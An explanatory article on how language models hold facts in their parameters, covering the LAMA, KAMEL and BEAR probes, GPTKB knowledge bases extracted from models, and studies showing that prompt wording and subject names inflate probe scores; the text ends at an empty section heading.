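# Language models as knowledge stores: how facts are held in parameters, and when a model can answer without documents

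## Facts, language models and the search pipeline

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Given the beginning of a sentence, it outputs how likely each possible next word is, and a chatbot such as ChatGPT builds its replies one likely word at a time. Developers train the model on a very large amount of text, using a procedure that adjusts its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output. The trained model completes "Dante was born in" with "Florence" without consulting an encyclopedia, even though nobody entered that fact by hand. Parametric knowledge means the facts that a model can produce from its trained parameters alone.

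In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) drew attention to this ability and suggested that a language model might serve some of the functions of a database of facts.

### Fact triples and knowledge bases

A fact triple is a fact written as (subject, relation, object). A knowledge base is a database of fact triples that returns the same stored entry however a user queries it. One of the largest is Wikidata, which volunteers edit and the Wikimedia Foundation hosts; by October 2026 it held more than 123 million entries. A simplified entry for Dante might contain these triples:

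- (Dante, born in, Florence)
- (Dante, died in, Ravenna)
- (Dante, wrote, The Divine Comedy)

A query is a triple with a gap in it. To find Dante's birthplace, a user submits (Dante, born in, X), and the database returns every value of X that completes a stored triple. In SPARQL, the usual query language for triples, a simplified form of this request is `SELECT ?x WHERE { Dante bornIn ?x }`. As Library Carpentry's *Introduction to querying* explains, the object of one triple can be the subject of another, so the triples form a graph and a query can follow several links. Asking for (Dante, born in, X) together with (X, located in, Y) returns Florence for X and Italy for Y.

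Knowledge bases also separate things that share a name. Wikidata has one identifier for Elvis Presley the singer and another for the album called *Elvis Presley*. Language models learn from strings of characters and have no such identifiers. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) gives the example of "Munich", which can mean the city or the 2005 film.

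To fill a knowledge base from text, a program has to find the names in a sentence, work out what each pronoun refers to, match the names to existing entries and recognise the relation between them. Petroni and colleagues point out that these steps often need hand-labelled examples and a fixed list of relations, and that errors in one step carry over into the next. A language model appealed to them because a user can simply give it a sentence with a blank to fill in.

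### Why predicting text rewards learning facts

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most large models learn by next-token prediction: at every position in the training text, the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, using only the tokens before it. The probability of a whole text is the product of these predictions:

p(w₁, …, w_N) = ∏ₜ p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

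To compute each factor, the network turns the preceding tokens into a vector h (a list of numbers), multiplies h by a learned matrix to give every vocabulary token a score, and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one.

Masked-word prediction trains a model to fill in a word hidden anywhere in a text, using the words on both sides. BERT, a Google model from 2018, learned this way from about 3.3 billion words of Wikipedia and books. Given "Dante was born in ___ in the year 1265", BERT can use the date after the blank as well as the name before it. A sentence with a blank like this is called a cloze statement, and Petroni and colleagues used such statements to build the LAMA probe, their test of factual knowledge.

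Both objectives reward a model for learning facts, though neither is defined in terms of facts. The training penalty for a next-token prediction is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Suppose the training text reads "Dante was born in Florence". A model that has learned only grammar spreads its probability after "in" over thousands of places and years. If Florence gets 0.1%, the penalty is about 6.9. A model that has learned the link between Italian poets and Italian cities might give Florence 5%, for a penalty of 3.0. One that connects Dante, birth and Florence can give it 90%, for a penalty of 0.1. Each time the fact appears in the training text, training shifts the parameters slightly towards that connection.

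Training rewards a model for predicting the text, whether or not the text is true. It therefore reinforces a common error as much as a common truth, and it barely reinforces a long-tail fact, one that appears rarely in the training data. *KARLA* (2026), which connects language models to knowledge bases, describes a family of models whose developers left looked-up factual values out of the training penalty. Those models were not rewarded for predicting the values, and they learned to look them up instead of memorising them.

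### Inside a transformer

In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe the transformer as the standard architecture for large language models. A transformer is a stack of near-identical blocks, each containing an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 96 blocks.

If each word in "Dante was born in" is one token, the model first replaces the four tokens with four vectors, each made up of hundreds or thousands of numbers. It predicts the next word from the vector at the last position, which at this stage represents only the word "in". Without any blocks, the model could do no better than guess what usually follows "in", whoever the sentence was about. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) works through this zero-layer case, in which the model can at best reproduce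 the statistics of adjacent tokens, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack".

Attention moves information between positions. An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, and each head carries out three steps, where xⱼ is the vector at position j:

1. Multiply each vector by a learned matrix: vⱼ = W_V xⱼ.
2. At position i, take a weighted sum over positions: rᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ.
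3. Multiply the sum by another learned matrix to get the head's output: W_O rᵢ.

The weight Aᵢⱼ sets how much information position i takes from position j. The head computes it by comparing the two positions' vectors, and in a next-token model each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. In the example, a head that puts a large weight on "Dante" carries information about the subject to the position of "in", where the model has to produce the answer. Another head might do the same for "born".

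The feed-forward layer applies the same function to the vector at each position separately, so any information it uses about other words must have arrived through attention. The function consists of two weight matrices with a non-linearity between them, and its intermediate stage typically has four times as many units as the vector has entries. Much of the search for stored facts has concentrated on this layer because its two matrices resemble the keys and values of a lookup table.

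Both kinds of layer add their output to the vector already there and leave the rest of it in place. The running vector at each position is the residual stream. If eᵢ is the starting vector at position i, and aᵢ and fᵢ are what the attention and feed-forward layers of a block add there, then after all the blocks

xᵢ = eᵢ + Σ (aᵢ + fᵢ), summed over the blocks.

(The formula leaves out a rescaling step called layer normalisation.) The final vector is therefore a sum of contributions, and researchers can ask how much each layer added to the score for "Florence". The sum alone does not show which layer supplied the fact, because a later layer's contribution depends on what earlier layers put into the stream. Elhage and colleagues experimented on models with at most two attention layers and no feed-forward layers, and they reported much less success in understanding the feed-forward part of full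 transformers.

### The search pipeline

A search engine, by contrast, stores documents and consults them when someone asks "Where was Dante born?" *Rethinking Search* (Metzler, Tay and colleagues, 2021), a research proposal from Google, reduces most such systems to three steps.

The system first indexes the documents. A traditional inverted index lists the documents that contain each word and where the word appears in them. It treats words as strings, so a search for "Dante birthplace" can miss a page that has only "Dante was born in Florence". Newer systems add a vector index, which represents each document as a list of numbers and places texts with similar meanings close together. Vector search finds more of the relevant documents but often returns more irrelevant ones too, and many engines combine both kinds of index.

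For each question, the system then retrieves candidate documents from the index, and a slower, more accurate model ranks them. A classical search engine stops there and leaves the user to find the answer in the list.

A question-answering system adds a reading step. DrQA, a 2017 system that Petroni and colleagues used for comparison, retrieves Wikipedia articles by matching weighted words, and a neural network then marks the span of text that answers the question. If asked where Dante was born, the retriever might return his biography and the reader would pick out "Florence". This type of reader can only copy text from the retrieved pages, so it fails whenever the retriever misses the right one.

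Retrieval-augmented generation puts a language model at the end of the search pipeline. The system retrieves passages from documents or records stored outside the model's parameters and adds them to the model's input along with the question. The model writes the answer in its own words and can combine several passages. Its parametric knowledge can also affect the answer, so if a passage gives one birthplace and the parameters favour another, the model may give either.

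Metzler and colleagues went further and proposed removing the index altogether, with one model trained on the documents in its place.

### What "stores" can mean

"The model stores this fact" can make three separate claims, and they need different evidence.

In the weakest sense, a model knows a fact if it can produce it. Petroni and colleagues define knowledge this way: a model knows the triple (Dante, born in, Florence) if it fills the blank in "Dante was born in ___" correctly. In *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini for triples about the engineer Vannevar Bush, then for triples about every entity named in the answers, and so on. They collected 101 million triples about 2.9 million entities. A second model compared a sample with web search results and rated 31% true, 61% plausible and 7% false. The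 team's 2026 edition, described in *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026), used the newer GPT-5.1 and a method that keeps namesakes apart. It holds 38.4 million triples, and human checkers judged 94.5% of a sample of 200 true and 2.0% false. The two editions differ in model, method and checking procedure, so the improvement can't be credited to the newer model alone.

Knowledge bases generated by language models can contain errors. An early GPTKB record for Dante places his birth in Florence and his death in Ravenna, but also classifies him as a film director. These knowledge bases also miss facts that a different prompt might have drawn out, so *GPTKB Studio* (2026), a tool for building them from any model, treats the extracted triples as a lower bound on what a model holds.

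Every fact that a model produces unaided must depend on its parameters. A stronger claim is that a small, identifiable subset of those parameters holds a given fact and little else. Testing this requires interfering with the network. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, searched for the attention heads and feed-forward units behind a single fact in a single question format, such as a multiple-choice question. For facts about countries' official languages in a model with 7 billion parameters, switching off the components they found cut accuracy on the targeted fact and format by 29% to 89%. Accuracy on other facts, and on the same fact in other formats, changed by at most 8%.

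That last figure bears on the strongest claim, that the model behaves like a database. If it does, "What is the capital of France?" and "The capital of France is ___" should both lead to one stored entry, and correcting that entry should change every answer that depends on it. If different formats rely on different parameters, a correction for one may not change the others. Elhelo and colleagues also followed two models through training. If a model has a single shared store and can already state a fact in one format, it should be able to state it in any other format it has learned to handle. In about half of the cases that could test this, the model failed to do so by the expected point. The failure rate depends on how strictly one defines a reliable answer, and fell to a third for the larger model at the strictest setting. Both models are small compared with the commercial systems of 2026,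 so the exact rates may not apply to those systems.

A card in *Puzzled By ChatGPT?* (2026), a jigsaw puzzle designed to teach the public about AI, is headed "ChatGPT is not a database" and says the model has no lookup strategy of its own. The heading fits the evidence on consistency. The card also says that knowledge "does not get stored as such anywhere", which is harder to defend because switching off a few units can remove one answer and leave the rest nearly intact.

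### When the documents can be left out

Someone building a question-answering system has to decide when the model can answer without documents. Leaving them out removes the need for an index and a retrieval step, frees space in the model's input, and avoids the risk that a bad passage will mislead the model. But readers then have no page to check the answer against, and the model lacks any facts newer than its training data.

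A model can easily give Dante's birthplace without documents, because the fact is famous and will not change. The name of the current mayor of Florence is just as easy to find in documents, but the answer stored in the model's parameters goes out of date when a new mayor takes office. The birthplace of a minor fourteenth-century notary may appear in a single archive catalogue, and a model that has not retained it will often name a plausible Tuscan town anyway. All three questions look alike to the system that receives them. Whether the system can leave out the documents therefore depends on how often the model answers correctly without them, and on whether the model can be made to signal which kind of question it has been given before anyone relies on the answer.

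## Testing models with fill-in-the-blank facts

Measuring how often a model answers correctly from its parameters requires a list of facts with known answers and a rule for marking the model's output. In 2019, Petroni and colleagues provided both with LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis), a collection of probes, which are test inputs that each check whether a model can produce a given fact. Later probes built on LAMA's design.

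### How LAMA turns triples into a test

Petroni and colleagues took their facts from four existing collections:

- Google-RE contains facts that people extracted by hand from Wikipedia. LAMA uses 5,527 of them, covering place of birth, date of birth and place of death.
- T-REx matches Wikidata triples to the Wikipedia sentences that state them. LAMA uses 34,039 facts from 41 relations, with at most 1,000 per relation.
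- ConceptNet is a database of common-sense relations, for example that ravens can fly. LAMA uses 11,458 facts from 16 relations.
- SQuAD is a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. LAMA uses 305 that make sense without the passage.

The team then turned each fact into a cloze statement. For Google-RE and T-REx, they wrote one template per relation by hand, such as "[S] was born in [O]", then filled in the subject and left the object blank. For ConceptNet, they took an existing sentence that contained both the subject and the object, and blanked out the object. They rewrote the SQuAD questions individually, so that "Who developed the theory of relativity?" became "The theory of relativity was developed by ___".

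The missing word is always the object of the triple, and it is always a single token. Producing a longer answer requires a search over token sequences, with settings such as how many candidates to keep and how to compare answers of different lengths. Petroni and colleagues did not want those settings to affect the measurement. Because of the single-token rule, they excluded two Google-RE relations whose objects mostly had several tokens.

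The models in the study also had vocabularies of very different sizes. BERT's had about 30,000 tokens, while ELMo's had about 800,000. A larger vocabulary contains more wrong tokens that could outrank the right one, so the team had every model rank only the roughly 21,000 tokens that all the vocabularies shared.

The main score is P@1, the share of test facts for which the model ranks the correct answer first. P@10 is the share for which the answer ranks in the top ten. The team calculated P@1 for each relation and then averaged over relations. If a subject had several valid objects, they removed the others listed in their data before ranking. They counted a model as knowing a fact if it filled the blank correctly, which was a demanding test because the correct token had to rank above roughly 21,000 others.

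### One probe, worked through

T-REx contains the birthplace of the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti. For "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in ___", BERT-large, the larger of the two BERT models in the study, produced this ranking:

| Rank | Token | Log probability | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rome | −1.8 | 17% |
| 2 | Florence | −1.8 | 17% |
| 3 | Naples | −1.9 | 15% |
| 4 | Milan | −2.4 | 9% |
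| 5 | Bologna | −2.5 | 8% |

The correct answer is Florence. BERT-large ranked it just below Rome, with the same probability after rounding, so the fact scores 0 on P@1 and 1 on P@10. P@1 doesn't reflect this near tie, or that BERT-large put about 65% of its probability on five Italian cities. The model was not guessing at random, although Conti's name alone could have suggested Italy.

The scoring also gives no credit for near-synonyms. For "English bulldog is a subclass of ___", BERT-large ranked "dogs" first, but the answer key has "dog". For the party of the Australian politician Gordon Scholes, it ranked "Labour" above "Labor", the spelling the party uses.

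Petroni and colleagues argued that their scores are a lower bound on what a model knows. For some relations they found templates that worked better than their own and others that worked worse, so a model that fails with one wording might succeed with another. They compared this to a database that stores a relation as "works-For" and returns nothing when a user asks for "is-working-for", even though it holds the fact. Their argument accounts for facts that a template fails to bring out but not for lucky guesses, which raise the score, so the score is not strictly a lower bound on knowledge.

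### BERT against the alternatives

Petroni and colleagues compared six language models with three kinds of baseline. The simplest baseline guesses the objects that occur most often for a relation in the test data, whatever the subject.

The second baseline is a relation extractor, a program that reads sentences and pulls out triples. Petroni and colleagues gave it Wikipedia sentences that stated the test facts. They also helped it match names to entities. In the more generous version, called oracle entity linking, the extractor was marked correct if it found any triple with the right relation in the sentence, even if the subject or object was wrong.

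DrQA, the search-and-read system from 2017, served as the baseline for the SQuAD questions. The table gives P@1 in percent.

| Facts | BERT-large | Most frequent objects | Relation extraction, oracle linking | DrQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-REx, all | 32.3 | 22.0 | 33.8 | – |
| T-REx, one-to-one relations | 74.5 | 1.8 | 10.0 | – |
| T-REx, many-to-one relations | 34.2 | 23.9 | 33.8 | – |
| T-REx, many-to-many relations | 24.3 | 22.0 | 36.7 | – |
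| Google-RE | 10.5 | 4.4 | 7.6 | – |
| SQuAD | 17.4 | – | – | 37.5 |

Across T-REx, BERT-large came within 1.5 points of an extractor that was given the relevant sentences and an oracle for linking entities. Without the oracle, the extractor scored only 6.1%. BERT-large's performance varied widely by type of relation. It did best on one-to-one relations such as "capital of", but these make up just 937 of the 34,039 facts. On many-to-many relations, such as which countries maintain diplomatic relations, it scored barely higher than a baseline that always guessed frequent objects. It scored only 1.4% on birth dates.

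DrQA answered more than twice as many SQuAD questions correctly as BERT-large did. Most of that gap disappears when a correct answer anywhere in the top ten counts (P@10). BERT-large reached 57.1% on this measure and DrQA 63.5%. BERT-large often ranked the right word near the top but not first, and it did so without documents or training on questions.

BERT-large roughly matched a knowledge base extracted from text, without needing the usual chain of error-prone programs. Petroni and colleagues also gave the relation extractor another 103 million words of text, but its performance hardly changed, while language models were improving as developers trained them on more text. They concluded that such models might one day be a practical substitute for automatically extracted knowledge bases.

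*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* makes a narrower claim than its title suggests. It compares BERT with databases that software extracted from text. Wikidata supplied the correct answers for T-REx, so it was not part of the comparison. On T-REx, both BERT-large and the extraction software returned the wrong object about two times out of three, and a database with that error rate would be of little use.

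BERT-large's score of 32.3% on LAMA's T-REx facts started this line of research, but it is no evidence of what current models can recall. BERT-large dates from 2018 and has 340 million parameters, while a 2022 model with 13 billion parameters scored 52.9% on the same facts after seeing ten solved examples per question.

### Longer answers and more relations

The single-token rule became a serious problem as the number of models grew. Wiland, Ploner and Akbik (2024) found in *BEAR* that RoBERTa-base, a successor to BERT, splits 88% of the names of UN member states into more than one token. Testing it on LAMA means discarding about 63% of the items, and adding more models to a comparison can shrink the shared vocabulary further. LAMA also depends on filling a blank in the middle of a sentence, while most newer models predict only the next token.

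*KAMEL* (Kalo and Fichtel, 2022) is a probe for next-token models. It has one question for each of 234 Wikidata relations and 200 test queries per relation, or 46,800 in total. Answers can be any length, some are numbers, and a query can have up to ten correct answers. Alternative names also count, so "USA" is accepted as well as "United States of America". Up to ten solved examples for the same relation come before each question to show the model how to format its output.

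They score each reply by precision (the share of the model's answers that are right) and recall (the share of the right answers that the model gave). Take the question of which languages Natalie Portman speaks, for which their example lists English, Spanish, Hebrew, Japanese and French. If a model replies "English; Spanish; French; Italian", three of its four answers are right, so precision is 75%. It has found three of the five correct languages, so recall is 60%. The F1 score combines the two:

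F1 = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) ≈ 0.67

The largest model Kalo and Fichtel tested, the 13-billion-parameter OPT-13b, scored 17.6% on KAMEL, compared with 52.9% on LAMA. KAMEL's new relations explain only part of the drop, because the model scored just 24.0% on KAMEL's queries for the 40 relations that both probes share. Kalo and Fichtel sampled their queries at random from everything with an English Wikipedia article, and many concern obscure places and people. For "shares border with", most of the queries were about small municipalities, and OPT-13b got none of them right. When asked for a birth year, it always gave a plausible four-digit number, but was wrong by 59 years on average.

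Wiland and colleagues went back to ranking, but they ranked whole sentences. Given the capital of Uganda as the test fact, their method fills the template "The capital of [X] is [Y]" with each of several candidate answers and asks the model how probable each complete sentence is. In their illustration, the sentence with Kampala gets a log probability of −6.2, Bandar Seri Begawan −7.1, Thimphu −8.4 and Buenos Aires −9.8, so the model passes. The ranking works because

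log p(answer | template) = log p(answer, template) − log p(template)

and the last term is the same for every candidate. For a next-token model, the log probability of a sentence is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens. Masked-word models define no such quantity, so Wiland and colleagues approximate it by hiding each token in turn, along with any later pieces of the same word, and adding up the results. One test can then cover both kinds of model, and answers can be of any length.

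BEAR has 7,731 items from 60 relations, and a larger edition has 40,916 items from 78 relations. For most relations, items in the smaller edition have about 23 candidate answers on average. Within a relation, every candidate is the right answer equally often, so a model gains nothing by always naming the most common one. Wiland and colleagues also left out relations that change quickly, such as a person's place of residence, because including them would favour models whose training text dates from the same period as the answers.

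Of the 22 models tested, Llama-2-13b scored highest, at 66.9%. BERT-large scored 19.9%, and random choice would score 4.7%. Larger models scored higher within a family, with OPT rising from 16.4% at 125 million parameters to 47.9% at 30 billion. But Mistral-7B, a later model with 7 billion parameters, scored 65.4%, so size was not the only factor.

OPT-13b took all three probes, so its results show how much the choice of test matters.

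| Probe | Relations | Test items | Form of the answer | OPT-13b | Score without using the subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA (T-REx part) | 41 | 34,039 | one token | 52.9% | 22.0% |
| KAMEL | 234 | 46,800 | up to ten answers of any length | 17.6% | 9.7% |
| BEAR | 60 | 7,731 | choice from a list | 45.4% | 4.7% |

The first two OPT-13b scores are F1 scores measured with ten solved examples, and the LAMA figure covers 40 of the 41 relations. The same parameters produced all three numbers. A probe score depends on both the model and the facts chosen for the test, so it doesn't measure the share of all facts that the model holds.

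### Whole knowledge bases from one model

LAMA, KAMEL and BEAR test only facts that their designers picked in advance, so they miss anything else a model knows. Hu and colleagues call this availability bias, and they built GPTKB in 2024 to avoid it. They prompt the model for everything it knows about an entity, with a hint to give many triples for famous subjects and few for obscure ones. They then do the same for the entities named in its answers. After ten rounds of this, they merge relation names that mean the same thing, such as "instanceOf" and "isA".

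The first run took 27 hours and cost $3,500. Hu and colleagues put the cost at about $0.0001 per correct triple, compared with an estimated $2 to $6 per triple in a knowledge base built by hand.

To check a triple against the web, the team search for its subject and object together and give the top five results to the judge model. *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and the 2026 edition used GPT-5.1. The accuracy figures below all come from automatic checks of 1,000 triples.

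| Edition | Model | Triples | Entities | API cost | True | Plausible | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTKB (2024) | GPT-4o-mini | 101 million | 2.9 million | $3,500 | 31% | 61% | 7% |
| GPTKB v1.5 (2025) | GPT-4.1 | 100 million | 6.1 million | $14,136 | 75.5% | 5.0% | 19.5% |
| GPTKB 2.0 (2026) | GPT-5.1 | 38.4 million | 1.6 million | $6,992 | 92.8% | 5.5% | 0.5% |

Part of the rise in true triples comes from better models. When Hu and colleagues ran the 2024 method on about 20,000 entities with each of three models, web results confirmed 38% of the triples from GPT-4o-mini, 69% from Llama 3.1 70B and 78% from GPT-4o. The share of false triples is harder to interpret. It rose from 7% to 19.5% between the first two editions while the "plausible" share fell from 61% to 5%, so the judge may have labeled unsupported triples differently. A manual check of 100 triples from v1.5 found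 75% correct and 14% incorrect.

Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025) examined GPTKB v1.5 in detail in *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*. GPTKB v1.5 is similar in size to DBpedia, a knowledge base extracted from Wikipedia with 75 million statements, but much smaller than Wikidata, which has 1.62 billion. They contrast its 75% accuracy with GPT-4.1's 90.2% on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, but the two tasks are quite different. MMLU also tests reasoning and supplies the possible answers, while GPTKB requires the model to produce its own statements about millions of entities.

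Of 50 triples that the auditors could not confirm, 32 had a real subject but the wrong object, usually a related one. For example, GPTKB lists William McKinley as the representative of Ohio's 7th congressional district, but he represented the 17th. Relations that hold in both directions also often appear in only one. Only 16% of the marriage triples have a counterpart with the spouses swapped. When Ghosh and colleagues prompted GPT-4.1 for 100 of the missing counterparts, it gave the right name 9% of the time.

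Some errors come from the construction method rather than the model. If the program identifies entities only by name, it accumulates duplicates, and one version built that way lists 365 members of the Eurozone. In the 2026 edition, Hu and colleagues gave each entity an identifier and a short description, and the number fell to 30, still above the true 21. They also estimate that 36.8% of the entities in that edition are missing from Wikidata. Human checkers confirmed that about nine in ten of a sample of these were real, so a probe drawn from Wikidata would miss a substantial part of what GPT-5.1 can produce.

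GPTKB's accuracy figures measure only precision, so they don't show how much a model left out. *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) measures both precision and recall. Its benchmark, BeQu, uses GPTKB's open-ended prompt on 10,000 entities from Wikipedia and compares the output with each entity's Wikipedia article and up to 20 web documents. For precision, a judge model decides whether these texts support each triple. For recall, it checks how many of about 110 reference triples per entity follow from the model's output.

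Giordano and Razniewski tested 20 models in September and October 2026. Commercial models did best, with several open-weight models close behind. Making a model follow a standard set of relation names raised precision substantially and lowered recall. The judge agreed with human raters on 84% of precision decisions but only 75% of recall decisions, so small differences in recall between models may not be meaningful. BeQu also brings back some of the old bias, because measuring recall requires reference texts, which limits the test to entities that people have already written about.

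## What a correct answer to a probe shows

Petroni and colleagues count a model as knowing a fact if it fills in the blank correctly. This test can miss a fact the model has stored if the template is unhelpful, and it can count a lucky guess as knowledge. Researchers developed ways to detect both errors mainly using BERT and the T-REx part of LAMA.

### Better wording, higher scores

In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) reasoned that a model might have learned a fact from a sentence very unlike LAMA's template for it. BERT ranked Intel first and Microsoft second when given "DirectX is developed by ___", but ranked Microsoft first when given "___ released the DirectX".

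They collected up to 40 prompts per relation by mining and paraphrasing. To mine prompts, they searched Wikipedia for sentences that contained both the subject and the object of a known triple, and kept the connecting words. To paraphrase prompts, they translated existing ones into German and back. They then selected prompts by accuracy on a separate set of Wikidata triples.

The best single prompts raised P@1 from 31.1% to 34.1% for BERT-base (110 million parameters) and from 32.3% to 39.4% for BERT-large. Weighted combinations of prompts reached 39.6% and 43.9%, respectively. Gains were much larger for some relations. Replacing "x is affiliated with the y religion" with "x who converted to y" added 60 points, and changing "plays in" to "plays at" in the template for an athlete's position added 23.

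Other researchers gave up the requirement that a prompt be readable. Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, let an algorithm write the prompts:

1. Put five or seven placeholder tokens between the subject and the blank.
2. Use up to 1,000 known facts for the relation to estimate which replacement tokens would most increase the probability of the correct answers.
3. Run the model on the most promising replacements, keep the best one, and repeat.

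The algorithm produced the prompt "[X] ediatric striker ice baseman defensive [Y]" for the position an athlete plays. The prompts are gibberish, but the seven-token versions raised BERT-base's precision at 1 (P@1) to 43.3%.

Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, went a step further with a method called OptiPrompt. They searched for the most effective token vectors directly, whether or not these matched any real token. For each relation, the method minimises

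L = −(1/|D|) Σ log P(blank = o | prompt containing s)

over a set D of known subject–object pairs (s, o). Only the prompt vectors change, and BERT's parameters stay fixed. P@1 rose to 48.6%.

### Prompts that learn the answers

OptiPrompt learned its prompts from about 800 examples per relation, so some of the correct answers may come from the prompts rather than from BERT-base. If none do, the rise from 31.1% with handwritten templates to 48.6% with OptiPrompt means that the templates missed more than a third of the facts that BERT-base could produce.

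Zhong and colleagues showed that training examples from Wikidata can help predict the test answers, even though the two sets share no examples. Researchers had assumed otherwise, since knowing that Dante was born in Florence should reveal nothing about where John Donne was born. But in the LAMA test set, French is the answer to 60% of the questions about native language, and Antarctica is the answer to 72% of the questions about continents. A simple word-counting classifier, with no language model, learned enough from the training examples to answer 24.6% of the test correctly. It reached 62% on questions about manufacturers because it learned, for example, that Chevrolet makes things with "Chevrolet" in their names.

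They ran a random-model control to test whether prompts pick up such patterns too. They gave a network with BERT's architecture random parameters and optimised prompts for it in the usual way. This network has never processed any text, so any correct answer must come from the examples used to train the prompt. OptiPrompt got 19.9% right with the random network, on a slightly reduced test set where the trained BERT-base scored 50.8%.

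AutoPrompt scored zero in the same control, but this does not rule out that its prompts supply answers, because a random network is harder to steer than a trained one. On the trained BERT, AutoPrompt found the prompt "[X] explorers voting municipal → consecrated ___" for the position a person held, and BERT completed it with "bishop" for every subject in the test. Shin and colleagues had tried to prevent this by banning proper nouns and answer words from the prompts.

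BERT may hold a fact that is also easy to guess, so subtracting the random network's score from the trained one's would not give the number of stored facts. Zhong and colleagues instead divided the test into 10,546 easy facts, which the word-counting classifier or a randomised BERT trained on the examples could predict, and 23,493 hard ones. The table gives P@1 for BERT-base in percent.

| Facts | Handwritten (LAMA) | Paraphrased | AutoPrompt | OptiPrompt |
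|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 31.1 | 34.1 | 42.2 | 48.6 |
| Easy | 41.5 | 47.0 | 68.2 | 75.6 |
| Hard | 24.3 | 25.6 | 26.7 | 33.0 |

(The AutoPrompt column is for the five-token prompts, which score slightly lower than the seven-token ones.)

AutoPrompt's gain over the handwritten templates falls from 11.1 points on all facts to 2.4 on the hard ones, and OptiPrompt's falls from 17.5 to 8.7. The handwritten templates therefore missed some facts that BERT holds, but far fewer than the gains on all facts suggest. Even 8.7 points may be too high an estimate, since the hard facts could contain patterns that all three predictors missed.

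Readable prompts can still give misleading results, although *Give Me the Facts!* (2023), a survey of factual probing, recommends more interpretable prompts as a way to make results more trustworthy. When BERT completed "[X] has the position of ___", it answered "bishop" 9.5% of the time. Adding "a" before the blank raised this to 50.9%, although only 27.3% of the correct answers are "bishop".

### Names that give the answer away

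Handwritten templates involve no training, but they still contain the subject's name. In *E-BERT*, Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019) tested BERT-base on the native languages of five French-speaking actors:

| Actor | BERT-base's answer |
|---|---|
| Jean Marais | French |
| Daniel Ceccaldi | Italian |
| Orane Demazis | Albanian |
| Sylvia Lopez | Spanish |
| Annick Alane | English |

The first answer counts as correct on LAMA. But Jean is a typical French name, and BERT's mistake about Ceccaldi, whose surname sounds Italian, suggests that it was relying on names. This works on most LAMA questions, because people with Italian-sounding names usually do speak Italian.

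Poerner and colleagues built LAMA-UHN (for "unhelpful names"), a harder version of the test, by deleting questions in two steps. They first removed every triple whose subject contains the answer, such as (Fiat Multipla, produced by, Fiat). This step deleted 12% of all questions and 81% of those about manufacturers.

They then used BERT itself to find personal names that suggest the answer. For the writer Fulvio Tomizza, they gave BERT "Fulvio is a common name in the following language: ___" and the same sentence with "Tomizza". BERT ranked Italian first both times, so they deleted the question about the language he used. They deleted a question if the correct answer ranked in the top three for at least one part of the name. This rule removed 58% of the questions about native language.

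BERT-base's score on the factual parts of LAMA fell from 29.2% to 22.3% after the first filtering step and to 20.2% after the second. On the T-REx part, Zhong and colleagues measured 21.8% for the handwritten templates after filtering, below the 23.8% that a program would get by always naming the most common answer. OptiPrompt reached 38.4%, though a trained prompt can also learn which answers are common.

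The filter may also delete facts that BERT does hold. For example, BERT may well have learned Tomizza's language from his biography, but the filter removes that question anyway. The remaining questions were not much harder in themselves. When Poerner and colleagues replaced each subject's name with a vector learned from Wikipedia's text and links, so that BERT had no name to go on, it scored 29.1% before filtering and 28.2% after. Most of the original BERT's drop therefore came from losing questions that the names helped it answer.

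### What the template contributes alone

A template can suggest an answer even without the subject's name. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, hid the subject as well as the object and gave BERT-large inputs such as "___ was born in ___". In more than half of the relations, the distribution of its answers had a correlation above 0.6 with the distribution when the subject was present.

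Cao and colleagues also built a second test, WIKI-UNI, with the same 41 relations as LAMA but with every answer correct equally often. The five most common answers to a relation cover 48% of its questions on average in LAMA, but only 8% in WIKI-UNI. BERT-large's five most frequent answers made up 58% of its output on LAMA and still made up 52% on WIKI-UNI, where its P@1 fell from 30.4% to 16.5%. Cao and colleagues described the model's method as guided guessing, in which the template supplies a set of likely answers and the subject has only a moderate influence on the choice.

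This also casts doubt on the search for better prompts. For the place where a person worked, the handwritten template "x used to work in y" scored 11.0%, while the mined prompt "x was born in y" scored 40.3%, although it is about a different relation. The answers the model gave most often to the mined prompt happened to match the most common answers in the test.

Cao and colleagues' evidence supports their conclusion that BERT-type models could not serve as reliable knowledge bases, but it does not show that BERT's correct answers are all guesses. On WIKI-UNI, a program that always named the most common answer would score 1.7%, about a tenth of BERT-large's score. Two sets of answers can also have similar overall distributions even if the subject determines many of the individual answers. Jiang and colleagues corrected for common answers by calculating accuracy separately for each distinct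 answer and then averaging. This cut the score for always giving the most common answer from 22.0% to 2.2%, but BERT-base's score only from 31.1% to 22.8%. The subject clearly affects the answer, though some of its effect may still come from cues in its name.

Some later probes put solved examples before each question, and these need similar care. Cao and colleagues found that an example such as "Obama was born in Hawaii" helped BERT recognise what type of answer to give, but did not help it choose the right answer among others of that type.

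### The same fact in different words

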